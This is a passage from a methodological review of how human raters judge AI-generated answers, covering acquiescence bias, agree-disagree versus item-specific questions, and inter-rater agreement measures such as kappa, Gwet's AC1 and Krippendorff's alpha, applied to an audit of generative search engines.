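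Rating presentation and content with separate statements showed differences that a single rating would hide. ChatGPT had the best scores of the seven models on the first three presentation statements, but it ranked between fourth and last on the content statements. When Bulian and colleagues described their criteria in the instructions to GPT-4, its content scores rose, with completeness going from 2.72 to 2.97, but its score for good presentation fell from 4.33 to 4.10.

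Two of the statements still combine two descriptions, "clear and easy to understand" and "neutral and unbiased". The terms in each pair are close enough in meaning that combining them probably did little harm.

In the ratings without criticisms, which are closest to the conditions of the audit, GPT-4 scored 4.49 for accuracy and 4.32 for completeness, almost as high as for presentation. Only the uncertainty statement scored much lower, at 3.38. Giving raters separate statements was therefore not enough to make them judge content separately from writing, even when they had a relevant degree.

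It's hard to say how much of the drop to 3.67 and 2.61 reflects real faults. To test this, Bulian and colleagues wrote 30 answers with known faults. The criticisms helped raters find these faults. A majority of the three raters found 77% of them with the criticisms and 60% without.

But the prompt told GPT-4 to express disagreement unless it fully agreed with the statement, so it was likely to find something to criticize. One question asked how much cows contribute to climate change, and the answer gave a figure for emissions from cattle and other livestock. GPT-4's criticism was that the answer left out ways to reduce emissions, which the question hadn't asked about. Any four-sentence answer leaves something out, and a rater who has just read what is missing will probably mark it down. The true level of completeness is likely between 2.61 and 4.32.

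Bulian and colleagues also checked whether passages from Wikipedia supported the main points of GPT-4's answers. The results had almost no correlation with any of the content ratings (0.03 for accuracy and -0.02 for completeness). Checking for support does not reveal whether an answer leaves out the most important fact.

### Perceived and measured help

Researchers can give people a task and measure whether an answer actually helped them do it. This is useful because people don't always prefer what helps them most. In an older experiment that Elangovan and colleagues describe, people preferred a two-level computer menu to a one-level menu, although they worked faster and made fewer mistakes with the one-level menu.

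In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) tested this with language models. Each of 162 people used one of six models to recreate an image, write a job-application message and invent funny acronyms. Beforehand, they saw a page describing either the model they were about to use or a better or worse one. They rated the model's usefulness and intelligence on multi-item scales before and after the session.

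The description of the model affected the ratings from the start. Before using the model, people who expected too much rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, and people who expected too little rated it at 4.79. The gap narrowed with use but did not close. The quality of the work depended on the actual model, not on the description.

Morabito and colleagues then looked at what predicted the change in each person's ratings of the model's usefulness and intelligence. The changes correlated with whether the model had met the person's expectations (0.47 for usefulness and 0.50 for intelligence) and with growth in the person's own confidence (0.47 and 0.36), but barely with the quality of the person's work (-0.01 and 0.11).

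The near-zero correlations may be too low, because noisy scores weaken measured correlations. GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores correlated with human scores at only about 0.30, which is about as well as the human scorers agreed with one another. People with better models still received higher scores for their work, so the scores were not pure noise. Also, each rating covered a model over a whole session rather than a single answer.

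In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people did better at a task while they had an AI assistant but had no reliable advantage in later rounds without it. After an unassisted round, they still rated their success higher than people who had never had the assistant rated theirs. Perceived and actual success correlated at 0.41, so people had a rough idea of how well they were doing.

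Perceived and measured help sometimes agree. In *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026), people using an assistant that offered help unprompted were most accurate, at 62%, and rated their own performance highest when the assistant adapted to them properly rather than wrongly or at random. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Large Language Models in Solving Simple Programming Tasks* (2025), a collaborative style of assistance led to faster work and generally higher satisfaction. The satisfied users still estimated that only about 6 to 10% of ChatGPT's output had contributed directly to their solutions.

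Feedback may account for part of the difference. A programmer soon finds out whether the code runs, but a person has no way to check whether an acronym is funny enough to win a prize. The audit's workers had even less feedback because they never used the answers, so their helpfulness ratings are probably a poor guide to how much the answers would have helped.

### The case for asking about impressions

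Liu and colleagues called the second rating "perceived utility" and did not claim to have measured real help. Impressions are worth studying if researchers label them as impressions. People rely on them to decide whether to keep reading, check a source or use the system again. A correct answer that looks useless may do no good because nobody reads it. To find out whether people are likely to trust badly supported answers, researchers also need to know how those answers seem to someone who has not checked them.

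For this purpose, it helps that raters have not checked the answer, because most users have not checked it either. But the raters need to resemble the users, and the audit's workers resembled them only partly.

The statement "The response is a helpful and informative answer to the query" could also be clearer, because raters must judge whether the answer is helpful, which they often cannot know. Worledge and colleagues instead asked to what extent the response seems to be useful, which any reader can answer.

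The greater risk is that researchers treat raters' impressions as evidence that answers are accurate. Elangovan and colleagues found that nine of 19 sampled papers from leading medical journals used ratings of this kind to assess whether answers were correct and complete. Expert raters would make such scores more credible, but they may also rely on impressions. Bulian and colleagues' raters had relevant degrees, and they gave GPT-4's answers 4.32 out of 5 for completeness when they were not shown criticisms of them.

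## Does asking for agreement raise the scores?

Some people tend to agree with a statement regardless of its content, a tendency survey researchers call acquiescence. Both statements in Liu and colleagues' audit praise the answer, so any acquiescence among the workers raised the scores. Survey evidence suggests that the effect is real but too small to explain averages of about 4.5 out of 5. The agreement format's other weaknesses probably matter more when researchers compare good systems.

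### The tendency to agree

To measure acquiescence, researchers can show a claim to a random half of the people and its opposite to the other half. Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026), in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, did this with true and false stories about American elections. Some people saw "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump", and others saw the same sentence with "DID NOT endorse". If nobody acquiesced, the share who accepted the first version would match the share who rejected the second.

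The experiment repeated one from 2020 by Hill and Roberts, in which the first share was 15 percentage points higher on average. Cruz and colleagues found a gap of 12 points on Lucid, the online panel Hill and Roberts had used, and only 5 points on a better panel.

On Lucid, acquiescence was strongest among people who claimed a postgraduate degree. Earlier research had found the opposite, and the pattern did not appear on the better panel, so Cruz and colleagues attribute it to careless and fraudulent respondents. The pattern weakened but did not disappear among people who had passed every attention check. The audit's qualifying test probably filtered out such respondents better than those checks did.

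Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010), in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options*, count more than a hundred studies of acquiescence and describe three explanations, each with some support:

- Some people are polite by temperament and dislike contradicting anyone.
- Some assume that the researchers believe the statement, and defer to them.
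- Some are "satisficing", the psychologist Jon Krosnick's term for giving an acceptable answer without much effort. People tend to look first for reasons why a statement might be true, and a person in a hurry stops there.

The last two could easily apply to paid raters, who have a reason to give the researchers what they seem to want if they hope for more work, and to hurry if they are paid by the answer.

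### From a judgement to a degree of agreement

Agreement items also require more mental steps than direct questions. *Towards a reconsideration of the use of agree-disagree questions* (Dykema, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2021) compares them with item-specific questions, whose options name the quality being rated (for example, from "not at all fluent" to "extremely fluent").

Suppose a rater thinks an answer is pretty fluent. With the item-specific question, the rater picks the nearest option, perhaps "very fluent". With the statement "The response is fluent", the rater has to decide whether "pretty fluent" is close enough to "fluent" to count as agreement, and then choose between Agree and Strongly Agree. The extra work makes shortcuts more tempting, and raters may convert the same judgement into different answers.

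The word "strongly" is also ambiguous. Saris and colleagues point out that some people use it to express an extreme position and others to express certainty. A rater who is certain that an answer is fairly fluent could reasonably choose Strongly Agree, since the audit's statement has no word such as "very" that would require more than fair fluency. The format could therefore raise scores even among raters who never acquiesce.

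Raters can disagree with some agreement items for opposite reasons. If the statement were "The response is somewhat helpful", one rater might disagree because the answer is useless and another because it is excellent. The audit's statements avoid this problem, since raters would hardly ever disagree with them because an answer was too fluent or too helpful.

### Experiments with both formats

Saris and colleagues compared the formats in four experiments within the European Social Survey, a large in-home interview survey. Each person answered questions on a topic twice, about an hour apart, usually in two different formats. Saris and colleagues used the correlations between the answers to estimate each question's "quality", the share of the variation in answers that comes from real differences in opinion. The rest comes from random error and from people's habits in using the options.

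Each experiment had three questions. The table gives the quality of each, averaged over countries.

| Topic | Countries | Item-specific questions | Statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| What doctors usually do | 14 | 0.21, 0.76, 0.74 | 0.48, 0.40, 0.37 |
| The person's own job | 10 | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | 0.64, 0.58, 0.60 |
| How much immigration to allow | 23 | 0.76, 0.77, 0.76 | 0.48, 0.51, 0.51 |
| Effects of immigration | 23 | 0.76, 0.81, 0.76 | 0.44, 0.45, 0.47 |

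The statements had five options from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", except those about jobs, which had four from "not at all true" to "very true".

Item-specific questions did better on 11 of the 12 questions. The exception was whether doctors keep the whole truth from their patients. Saris and colleagues think people don't know this, so their answers were poor in either format. Raters have a similar problem when they judge whether an answer on an unfamiliar subject is informative, and better options won't give them the missing knowledge.

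The gaps in the table may exaggerate the effect of the format, because the wording often changed too. On immigration policy, the item-specific question was whether the country should allow many, some, a few or no people to come, while the statement was that it should allow more. Someone who thinks the country already admits many people, and is right to, could choose "many" and disagree with the statement. On the effects of immigration, all three statements were negative, while the item-specific questions named both a good and a bad outcome.

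These experiments also don't show whether agreement items produce higher averages. A question can have low quality because people use its options inconsistently, without choosing higher ones on average.

Dykema and colleagues reviewed 20 experiments on the two formats, including these, and found a less one-sided picture. The table counts the studies by result for four of the outcomes in the review. (Straightlining is giving much the same answer to every question in a group.)

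| Outcome | Item-specific better | No consistent difference | Agreement better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Reliability | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Acquiescence | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Straightlining | 2 | 2 | 1 |

One of the four studies with no clear difference in acquiescence was about websites, a topic closer to rating an answer than most survey topics are. Dykema and colleagues still recommend item-specific questions for most purposes, but they warn that the two versions in these experiments often differ in several ways.

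*Much ado about acquiescence* (Lelkes and Weiss, 2015) is one of the studies that found no advantage for item-specific questions. It used questions from the 2012 American National Election Study about whether people feel they can influence politics. The agreement items were as reliable and valid as the item-specific ones, even among the people most likely to acquiesce. In *Measurement error when surveying issue positions*, random error made up 23% of the variation in answers to questions about political issues, and acquiescence and other format effects together accounted for very little.

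On the other side, *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* (2026) reports 160 tests in which acquiescence could badly distort the relationship between two attitudes, sometimes making a positive relationship look negative or the reverse. The size of the bias varied with the sample and the attitude. This could explain much of the disagreement between studies, and it means that applying a figure from a political survey to ratings of text is risky. The case for item-specific questions is still fairly good, because they rarely do worse than agree-disagree questions.

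### The number of options and the neutral one

If researchers use agreement items, five options seem to be a good choice. *Choosing the Number of Categories in Agree-Disagree Scales* (Revilla, Saris and Krosnick, 2009) analysed four experiments with over 45,000 people in 23 countries. Average quality was 0.53 with five options, 0.39 with seven and 0.38 with eleven. Random error was about the same for five and seven options, but personal habits had more influence with seven. Revilla and colleagues suggest that more options leave more room for people to interpret the scale in their own way.

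The comparison slightly disadvantages the longer scales, because they had labels only at the two ends, while every option on the five-point scales was labelled. Revilla and colleagues used earlier estimates of the effect of labels to calculate that full labelling would raise the seven-point scale's figure only to 0.42. They had no data on scales with fewer than five options.

People's habits in using a scale can also make two ratings look more closely related than they are. Revilla and colleagues give an example in which two opinions truly correlate at 0.4. With five-point agreement items, the observed correlation would be 0.39, close to the true value, but only 0.21 of it would come from the opinions. The other 0.18 would come from people using the scale in the same way both times. In the audit, the same worker rated an answer's fluency and helpfulness on identical scales, so some of the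 correlation between those ratings may also come from these habits.

The neutral option is supposed to mean halfway between agreeing and disagreeing, but Dykema and colleagues cite studies in which most people who chose it said they had no opinion. The audit had no "I don't know" option, so a worker who couldn't tell whether an answer was informative may have chosen Neutral. That counts as a 3, well below the audit's average, even though the worker found no fault with the answer.

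Removing the neutral option would not solve this. A World Bank blog post reports that a middle option draws 6% to 23% of people, most of whom would otherwise mildly agree or disagree. Without it, many raters who can't judge an answer would presumably choose Agree. A separate "I don't know" option, like the one in Bulian and colleagues' climate study, keeps these raters' scores out of the average. But it may not reduce acquiescence among the rest. On the better panel in Cruz and colleagues' experiment, the wording of the claims seemed to matter more when people could answer "Not sure".

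### Framing in studies of generated text

Acquiescence is one way the wording of a question can affect ratings. Schoch, Yang and Ji (2020), in *This is a Problem, Don't You Agree?*, discuss others under the heading of framing, or how researchers ask something rather than what they ask. For example, "How much more fluent is sentence A versus sentence B?" suggests that A is more fluent. A neutral version is "How do sentence A and sentence B compare in terms of fluency?"

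Instructions can have a similar effect. If a researcher's examples of good writing happen to resemble the output of the researcher's own system, raters may treat that style as the standard. Raters may also guess which system the researcher hopes will win. Schoch and colleagues cite an experiment on interactive devices in which people tended to prefer the device they believed the interviewer had developed, even when it was worse.

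These are reasons for concern rather than evidence that published ratings are wrong, since Schoch and colleagues wrote an opinion paper and invented the examples about generated text. Liu and colleagues' audit avoids the most obvious problem because none of the four search engines was their own. However, the two statements and the introduction to the task do contain some positive framing.

Readers can spot such framing only if researchers publish what raters saw. Schoch and colleagues took a random sample of 81 papers on text generation from 2019 and 2020. Of the 51 that used human evaluation, only 8 gave the wording of the questions, so readers of the other 43 can't tell whether raters were asked to agree or disagree with a statement. Mei and colleagues later found that about half of recent papers include rater guidelines, which suggests some improvement, although guidelines don't always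 contain the exact questions.

Researchers may be slow to change their questions even when they know about the problems. In *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022) observe that better ways of evaluating generated text rarely become widespread.

### Rewriting the two statements

Researchers could rewrite the audit's statements as item-specific questions or balance each one with a negative statement. Either way, it makes sense to separate the joined qualities first. A rater who finds an answer fluent but not cohesive should disagree with both "The response is fluent and cohesive" and "The response is awkward and disjointed", so the second statement is not a true opposite of the first.

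Here are possible versions:

| Quality | Item-specific question | Balanced pair of statements |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent | How fluent is the response? | "The response is fluent." / "The response is awkward to read." |
| Cohesive | How cohesive is the response? | "The response is cohesive." / "The response is disjointed." |
| Helpful | How helpful does the response seem as an answer to the query? | "The response seems helpful." / "The response seems useless." |
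| Informative | How informative does the response seem as an answer to the query? | "The response seems informative." / "The response seems to contain little information." |

The item-specific questions could all have the options "not at all", "slightly", "moderately", "very" and "extremely". Four of these describe some degree of the quality, whereas an agreement item has only two positive options. The extra positive options are useful for rating current models, whose answers are nearly always fluent to some degree.

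The main drawback is that raters answer four questions instead of two. Researchers also could no longer compare their scores with those from earlier studies. A rater who thinks an answer is very fluent might choose Strongly Agree in the audit, which scores 5, but "very fluent" would score 4 on the new question. An average of 4.2 on the new question could therefore reflect better writing than 4.5 on the old one.

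In a balanced pair, the researcher reverses the score for the negative statement, so that Strongly Disagree counts as 5, and averages the two scores. Suppose a group's averages without acquiescence would be 4 for "fluent" and 2 for "awkward to read", and acquiescence adds 0.3 to each. The raw averages are then 4.3 and 2.3. Reversing the second gives 3.7, and the mean of 4.3 and 3.7 is 4, so the bias cancels out.

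Mixing positive and negative statements works for the group's average but not for every rater. Someone who marks Strongly Agree for everything gets a 5 on a positive statement and, after reverse scoring, a 1 on a negative one, which average to 3. Saris and colleagues object that there is no reason to think such people belong in the middle. Negative statements are also harder to answer. In the experiment about doctors, two of the three statements had a quality of 0.40 and 0.37 when they contained "usually", but only 0.18 and 0.20 when they contained "rarely". Dykema and colleagues add that exact opposites are difficult to find, and that disagreeing with a statement containing "not" requires a double negative. "Awkward to read" avoids the "not", but some raters will find a text neither fluent nor awkward.

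Full balancing would take eight ratings per answer, four times as many as in the audit. Showing each rater either the positive or the negative version at random would take fewer ratings, and Cruz and colleagues recommend this for agreement items that researchers cannot avoid. The difference between the two groups then shows roughly how strong acquiescence is, but researchers cannot use it to correct the score of any single answer.

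### How much does it matter for language models?

The direct test would be to have people rate the same language-model answers in both formats, with random assignment. A search found no such study. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, varied the format of questions given to language models rather than people. Changing questions into a yes-or-no format significantly changed the models' responses, so the wording would still matter if a model replaced the human raters.

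Cruz and colleagues' results allow a rough guess at how much acquiescence raises people's ratings. The gap between the two versions of a claim was 5 to 15 percentage points, but it combines extra agreement with the positive version and with the negative one. If the two are equal, the positive version gained about 2.5 to 7.5 points. If acquiescence moved 7.5% of the audit's ratings up by two options, from Disagree to Agree, the average would rise by 0.15. Without that rise, the audit's average for perceived utility would still be 4.35.

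The true effect could be smaller, because the audit's workers had just read the text they were judging, whereas many people in the political surveys had little idea whether the claims were true. It could also be larger if the workers were more rushed. Agreement items don't guarantee high scores, since averages were lower in the studies by Gao and colleagues and by Bulian and colleagues.

If asking for agreement raised every system's scores equally, the ranking of the systems and the gaps between them would not change. The increase would affect only claims about the absolute level of the scores, such as "users find these answers very helpful".

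The ranking can change if the raters who acquiesce more also rate more of one system's answers. Revilla and colleagues cite research that found people's tendency to acquiesce quite stable over time, so a worker who agrees too readily may do so across hundreds of answers. Suppose some workers rate everything half a point too high, and they rate 30% of one system's answers but 20% of another's. The first system's average would rise by 0.05 more than the second's, which is larger than NeevaAI's 0.03 lead over Bing Chat for fluency in the audit. Random assignment makes a large imbalance unlikely, and having the same worker rate all four answers to a query would remove it.

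Acquiescence can also hide differences between answers near the top of the scale. Suppose one answer deserves Agree and another Strongly Agree. A rater who moves every rating up by one option will mark both Strongly Agree. Many of the audit's ratings were already at the top, so acquiescence could raise only the others. This would favour the weaker systems, whose ratings have more room to rise, and make the gaps between systems look smaller than they are.

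## Do raters agree with one another?

The audit's workers usually gave matching ratings, but much of that agreement could be because they rated nearly every answer highly. Two people who mark Agree for almost everything will match most of the time, even if they notice different things.

### What 88.5% agreement means

Liu and colleagues had 250 of the answers rated by three workers each. Pairs of workers gave matching ratings 88.5% of the time for fluency and 86.4% for perceived utility. The five options had been merged into Disagree, Neutral and Agree, so a worker who chose Agree matched one who chose Strongly Agree.

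The two percentages don't measure whether workers agreed on when to choose Strongly Agree over Agree. Disagreements about that choice probably matter most, because the four systems' averages all lie between 4.34 and 4.62, and the gaps between them probably depend mainly on how often workers chose the higher rating.

Liu and colleagues also compared each rating with the majority of the three. They report F1 scores, which measure how well two sets of labels match, of 94.1 for fluency and 93.1 for perceived utility. These scores add little evidence because they follow almost directly from the pairwise figures. When two workers outvote the third, two of the three pairs disagree, but only one of the three ratings differs from the majority. The share of outvoted ratings is therefore about half the share of mismatched pairs. For fluency, 11.5% of pairs are mismatched, so about 6% of ratings are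 outvoted and about 94% match the majority.

### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa is the best-known way to allow for lucky matches. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to measures of agreement, gives the formula:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance would produce, and a negative value means less than that.

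Chance agreement depends on how often raters use each option. If 93% of the fluency ratings were Agree, 4% Neutral and 3% Disagree after merging, two workers choosing at random in those proportions would both choose Agree 0.93 × 0.93 = 86.5% of the time. Including the cases where both choose Neutral or both choose Disagree, chance agreement is 86.74%. Kappa is then (0.885 − 0.8674) / (1 − 0.8674), or about 0.13, which is very low.

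The table repeats the calculation for other assumed shares.

| Assumed shares (Agree, Neutral, Disagree) | Chance agreement | Kappa for fluency | Kappa for perceived utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93%, 4%, 3% | 86.7% | 0.13 | −0.03 |
| 90%, 6%, 4% | 81.5% | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| 85%, 9%, 6% | 73.4% | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Changing the assumed shares by a few percentage points moves agreement beyond chance from almost none to a fair amount. The top row, which assumes that 7% of the fluency ratings were Neutral or Disagree, is close to the worst case. The share in the sample must have been at least 5.75%, because every mismatched pair contains at least one rating other than Agree.

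Liu and colleagues released the workers' ratings, so anyone can calculate the actual share of each rating across the whole audit, although the documentation does not list these shares. The file is described as having one set of ratings per answer, which is not enough to recalculate agreement on the 250 answers.

The documentation reports 11,037 citation judgements, in which workers chose full support for 73%, partial support for 17% and no support for 10%. Two workers choosing at random in those proportions would match 57% of the time. In the sample of 250 answers, pairs of workers matched on 82.0% of citation judgements, which gives a kappa of about 0.58. This is an estimate, because the shares and the agreement come from different sets of judgements. Workers matched less often on citations than on fluency, but they may have been more consistent once chance is taken into account.

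Mei and colleagues found a similar pattern when three annotators read papers and answered questions about how the researchers had run their human evaluations. The annotators matched the lead authors' answers 81% of the time on yes-or-no questions and 69% of the time on questions with more options, but kappa was nearly the same, at 0.51 and 0.52. Kappa corrects for chance matches, which are more common when there are only two options.

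### When nearly every answer is good

Kappa can also understate agreement. Suppose two raters judge whether each of 100 answers is fluent, and they agree on 90. If each rater calls half the answers fluent, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.80. Now suppose each rater calls 95 answers fluent and rejects five, with no answer rejected by both. They still agree on 90, but chance agreement is 90.5%, so kappa is −0.05.

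Researchers call this the kappa paradox. The raters in the second case may be just as careful as those in the first, but their sample contains hardly any bad answers, so they have little chance to show it.

How much the low kappa matters depends on what researchers want to show. The 90% agreement is decent evidence that people find the answers fluent. But the low kappa is a reason to doubt claims that one system writes more fluently than another, because the raters did not agree on which answers were worse.

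Some other indices avoid the paradox by estimating chance agreement differently. Bennett's S assumes that every option is equally likely. Gwet's AC1 was designed for lopsided ratings. As more ratings fall on one option, its estimate of chance agreement goes down, whereas kappa's goes up. Here are the results for the audit's 88.5% agreement on fluency, using the top and bottom rows of the earlier table:

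| Index | Chance agreement if 93% chose Agree | Result | Chance agreement if 85% chose Agree | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | 86.7% | 0.13 | 73.4% | 0.57 |
| Bennett's S | 33.3% | 0.83 | 33.3% | 0.83 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 6.6% | 0.88 | 13.3% | 0.87 |

Ratings that show excellent agreement by AC1 may show poor agreement by kappa. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Beyond Correlation* that these corrections for chance agreement rest on assumptions about the mistakes people make. Bennett's S is about right if inattentive workers pick options at random, but kappa is closer to the truth if they mark Agree by default, because chance matches are then common. Research on acquiescence suggests that at least some of these workers would mark Agree, so a high AC1 on an agreement item is not very reassuring.

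A better solution is to add some clearly badly written answers to the sample. Careful raters can then show that they notice bad writing, and all three indices should be high. James also recommends reporting a confidence interval, the range in which the true value probably lies. This would be useful for the audit because kappa depends heavily on the few answers, about 43 of 250, whose fluency workers disagreed about.

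### Measures that keep all five options

Researchers don't have to merge the options. Krippendorff's alpha, which works for any number of raters and can handle missing ratings, can treat a near miss as a smaller disagreement than a wide one. The formula is:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

A simple way to measure disagreement is to square the difference between two ratings, so a 5 and a 4 count as 1, and a 5 and a 2 count as 9. Suppose 58% of ratings are 5, 35% are 4, 4% are 3 and 3% are 2, which gives the audit's average fluency of 4.48. Two ratings drawn at random would have an average squared difference of about 1.02. If 60 of every 100 pairs of ratings for the same answer match exactly, 35 differ by one point and 5 differ by two, the observed average is (35 × 1 + 5 × 4) / 100 = 0.55. Alpha is then 1 − 0.55 / 1.02, or about 0.46.

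Two workers choosing at random in these proportions would match exactly 46% of the time, compared with 87% after merging the options. Keeping all five options makes it much easier to distinguish agreement from chance. Alpha still tends to be low when nearly all answers deserve the same rating, though James considers it less sensitive to this than kappa.

*Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge* (Alam, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) instead used a within-group agreement index, which compares the spread of a text's ratings with the widest possible spread, where half the raters choose 1 and half choose 5. Two people rated each of 8,617 texts, which were in six languages and included answers to questions, translations, summaries, paraphrases and headlines. The average rating was 4.33, and overall agreement was 0.84 out of 1, which the paper describes as high.

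However, the index does not correct for ratings that cluster near the top of the scale. Two ratings drawn at random from the assumed fluency ratings above would score about 0.9, because both would usually be 4 or 5. A score of 0.84 therefore shows that raters seldom gave very different ratings, but not that they agreed on which texts were better. Paraphrases had the lowest agreement, 0.73, and the lowest average rating, 3.84. Alam and colleagues suggest that paraphrases are more subjective to judge. Agreement may also have been lower because the ratings of paraphrases clustered less near the top.

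Clarity, which covers fluent, concise and well-structured writing, is the closest of the study's four qualities to fluency. Agreement on clarity was 0.80, the lowest of the four, and only 0.68 for summaries. Bulian and colleagues' raters mostly found it easier to agree about writing than about content, but that evidently isn't true in every setting.

### Noisy ratings, stable averages

Low agreement on single texts doesn't necessarily spoil a comparison of systems. Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, tested this with five summaries of each of 100 news articles, four by different systems and one reference summary. They asked about coherence and repetition rather than fluency because they had found that many recent systems were too fluent to tell apart.

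They divided the articles into 20 blocks of five. For each block, three crowdworkers rated all 25 summaries on a seven-point scale, and nobody worked on more than one block. This took 60 workers and produced 1,500 ratings for each quality. In a parallel experiment, workers ranked the five summaries of each article from best to worst.

Steen and Markert calculated Krippendorff's alpha and split-half reliability, which measures how similarly two independent runs of a study would score the systems. To find it, they randomly split the ratings into two halves with no workers or articles in common, calculated each system's average rating in each half, and correlated the two sets of averages. They did this 1,000 times and took the mean correlation.

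| Quality and method | Alpha | Split-half reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence, rated | 0.22 | 0.96 |
| Coherence, ranked | 0.43 | 0.98 |
| Repetition, rated | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| Repetition, ranked | 0.18 | 0.91 |

Workers agreed only a little on the coherence of single summaries, but the two halves gave nearly the same system averages. Each system's average in a half came from 150 ratings, so one odd rating hardly moved it. The systems also differed a lot, with averages from 3.52 to 5.25.

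The gaps were much smaller in the audit, where the four search engines' fluency scores spanned only 0.19 points. The audit therefore needed far more ratings to separate them, and it had over 1,000 for each system. Even in Steen and Markert's data, where the split-half figure was high, not every comparison was clear. The reference summaries scored 4.33 for coherence and one system scored 4.17, but the difference was not statistically significant. When workers ranked the summaries instead of rating them, that system came out slightly ahead.

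Ranking was more reliable than rating for coherence and took less working time to reach the same precision, but rating did better for repetition. Most summaries had no repetition and received the top score of 7, but the ranking task did not allow ties, so workers had to rank equally good summaries. Several said this was difficult. The fluency of current models is probably more like repetition than coherence, since most answers have no obvious faults. A forced ranking could therefore be largely arbitrary.

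Steen and Markert also found that, for a fixed number of ratings, collecting one rating each for many summaries compares systems better than collecting several for each of fewer summaries. A second rating improves the score of one summary, but researchers learn more about the system by rating a new one. This supports Liu and colleagues' decision in the audit to collect one rating for most answers and check agreement on a smaller sample.

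Having many ratings from very few people is riskier. Steen and Markert simulated studies in which all systems were equally good and three people rated every summary of 100 articles. A common statistical test should have found a false difference in 5% of these studies, but it found one in about 40%. The test treats each rating as independent, but if one rater likes a certain system's style, that preference affects the ratings for all 100 articles. Even with 60 raters, the false-positive rate was about 3 percentage points too high. Steen and Markert recommend mixed-effects models, which estimate how raters differ in strictness and in the systems they prefer.

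### Is disagreement a fault?

All these measures treat disagreement as error, but some of it may reflect real differences between readers. Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2018), in *Rethinking the Agreement in Human Evaluation Tasks*, argue that people judge language differently for reasons that no instructions can remove. A teacher may reasonably find a long explanation helpful, while someone cleaning wine off a carpet may just as reasonably want two lines of advice.

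They also warn that trying too hard to raise agreement can make systems write worse. Suppose a researcher tells raters that a fluent answer has only short sentences and no idioms. Raters could apply this rule very consistently, but their ratings would be a less valid measure of fluency, and a system that scored well would write stiffly.

Amidei and colleagues returned to the subject in *Agreement is overrated* (2019), where they looked at 135 papers on generated text. Most ratings in this field are not reliable enough by the usual standards. They argue for using correlation to assess reliability. If one rater gives four answers 3, 4, 3 and 4, and a more generous rater gives them 4, 5, 4 and 5, their ratings never match. But the raters agree completely on which answers are better, and their ratings correlate perfectly.

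Correlation works well when both raters judge answers from every system, because the more generous rater then raises every system's scores equally. In the audit, where most answers had only one rater, correlation would not show whether a generous worker had rated more of one system's answers. It also works poorly when most answers get the same rating, because raters then have few differences between answers to agree on.

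Amidei and colleagues are right that low agreement doesn't prove that ratings are bad. But careless raters also disagree with others, and researchers could use this argument to excuse almost any poor data. *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* traces disagreement to the annotator, the data and the context. For ratings of answers, these sources could be a rater's taste, a question with two reasonable meanings, or a run of weak answers just before the one being rated. Researchers can reduce the last two with clearer questions and a random order, but they may want to keep differences in taste.

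Researchers can separate taste from carelessness by having the same people rate the same answers again some weeks later. A rater who prefers short answers should give similar ratings both times, but one who clicked without reading probably won't.

Other studies suggest that at least part of the disagreement is avoidable. In *RankME* (2018), people compared texts and scored them on a continuous scale, which gave significantly more consistent ratings than traditional methods. In *One Prompt To Rule Them All* (2024), three people rated summaries of opinions in two rounds. Between rounds, alpha rose from 0.55 to 0.84 for fluency and from 0.50 to 0.80 on average over seven qualities. A rise this large suggests that the first-round disagreements were not all fixed differences in taste, but it does not show that the second-round ratings were more accurate, since raters can also become more alike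 by adopting the same mistaken standard.

### Crowdworkers and trained raters

According to James, new raters tend to vary more, but feedback, good examples and practice make them more consistent. For tasks that don't need special knowledge, the combined judgements of several untrained people can be very reliable. *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (2025) found that crowdworkers' comparisons of pairs of answers were reliable and cost-effective. Specialist subjects such as law often require experts, though a group of similar experts may agree partly because they share biases.

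The audit's workers fall somewhere in between, since they were crowdworkers with some training. Most of that training covered citations, so it may have done little to give them a shared idea of what "fluent" or "helpful" means.

Before hiring crowdworkers, Worledge and colleagues themselves rated answers from all seven of their systems to 80 queries. Both groups tended to give higher fluency and utility ratings as systems wrote more freely instead of copying passages. This agreement is encouraging, but the researchers knew what they were testing, so their ratings were not an independent check.

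Trained raters still had low alphas on some of Bulian and colleagues' statements, so training does not guarantee agreement. Comparing alphas across studies cannot show which raters were better, because the texts, scales and spread of quality differ.

### Would another team get the same scores?

Agreement among raters in one study doesn't guarantee that a second team would get the same result. Suppose one team teaches its raters that a bulleted list cannot be cohesive, and another teaches that it can. The raters within each team could agree closely with one another, while the two teams give the same answers very different scores. Researchers would discover this only if other people repeated the study.

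Human evaluations are hard to repeat because papers leave out so much. Mei and colleagues looked for 20 details that matter for repeating an evaluation, and more than half of the papers gave seven or fewer. Among papers with more than one rater, only 51% reported how well the raters agreed. The typical study had three raters and 170 rated samples. No paper used a power analysis to calculate how many ratings it needed to detect a difference of a given size. Only 22% described any procedure to ensure the quality of the ratings.

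ReproHum is a project in which many laboratories set out to repeat earlier human evaluations. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) describe the search for suitable studies in *Missing information, unresponsive authors, experimental flaws*. Only 13% of the papers they considered had enough obtainable information and were practical to repeat. All but one of the experiments they then chose turned out to have flaws that made a repeat of doubtful value. The laboratories therefore planned to standardize each experiment and run the new version twice, instead of repeating the original. Two matching runs would show that the improved method is reliable, but not that the original scores were.

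The audit would be easier to repeat than most studies because its materials are public. Another team could have new workers rate the same answers from 2023, even though the search engines have since changed or closed. YouChat would probably still score higher than Bing Chat for both fluency and perceived utility, but NeevaAI's lead of 0.03 over Bing Chat for fluency could easily reverse.

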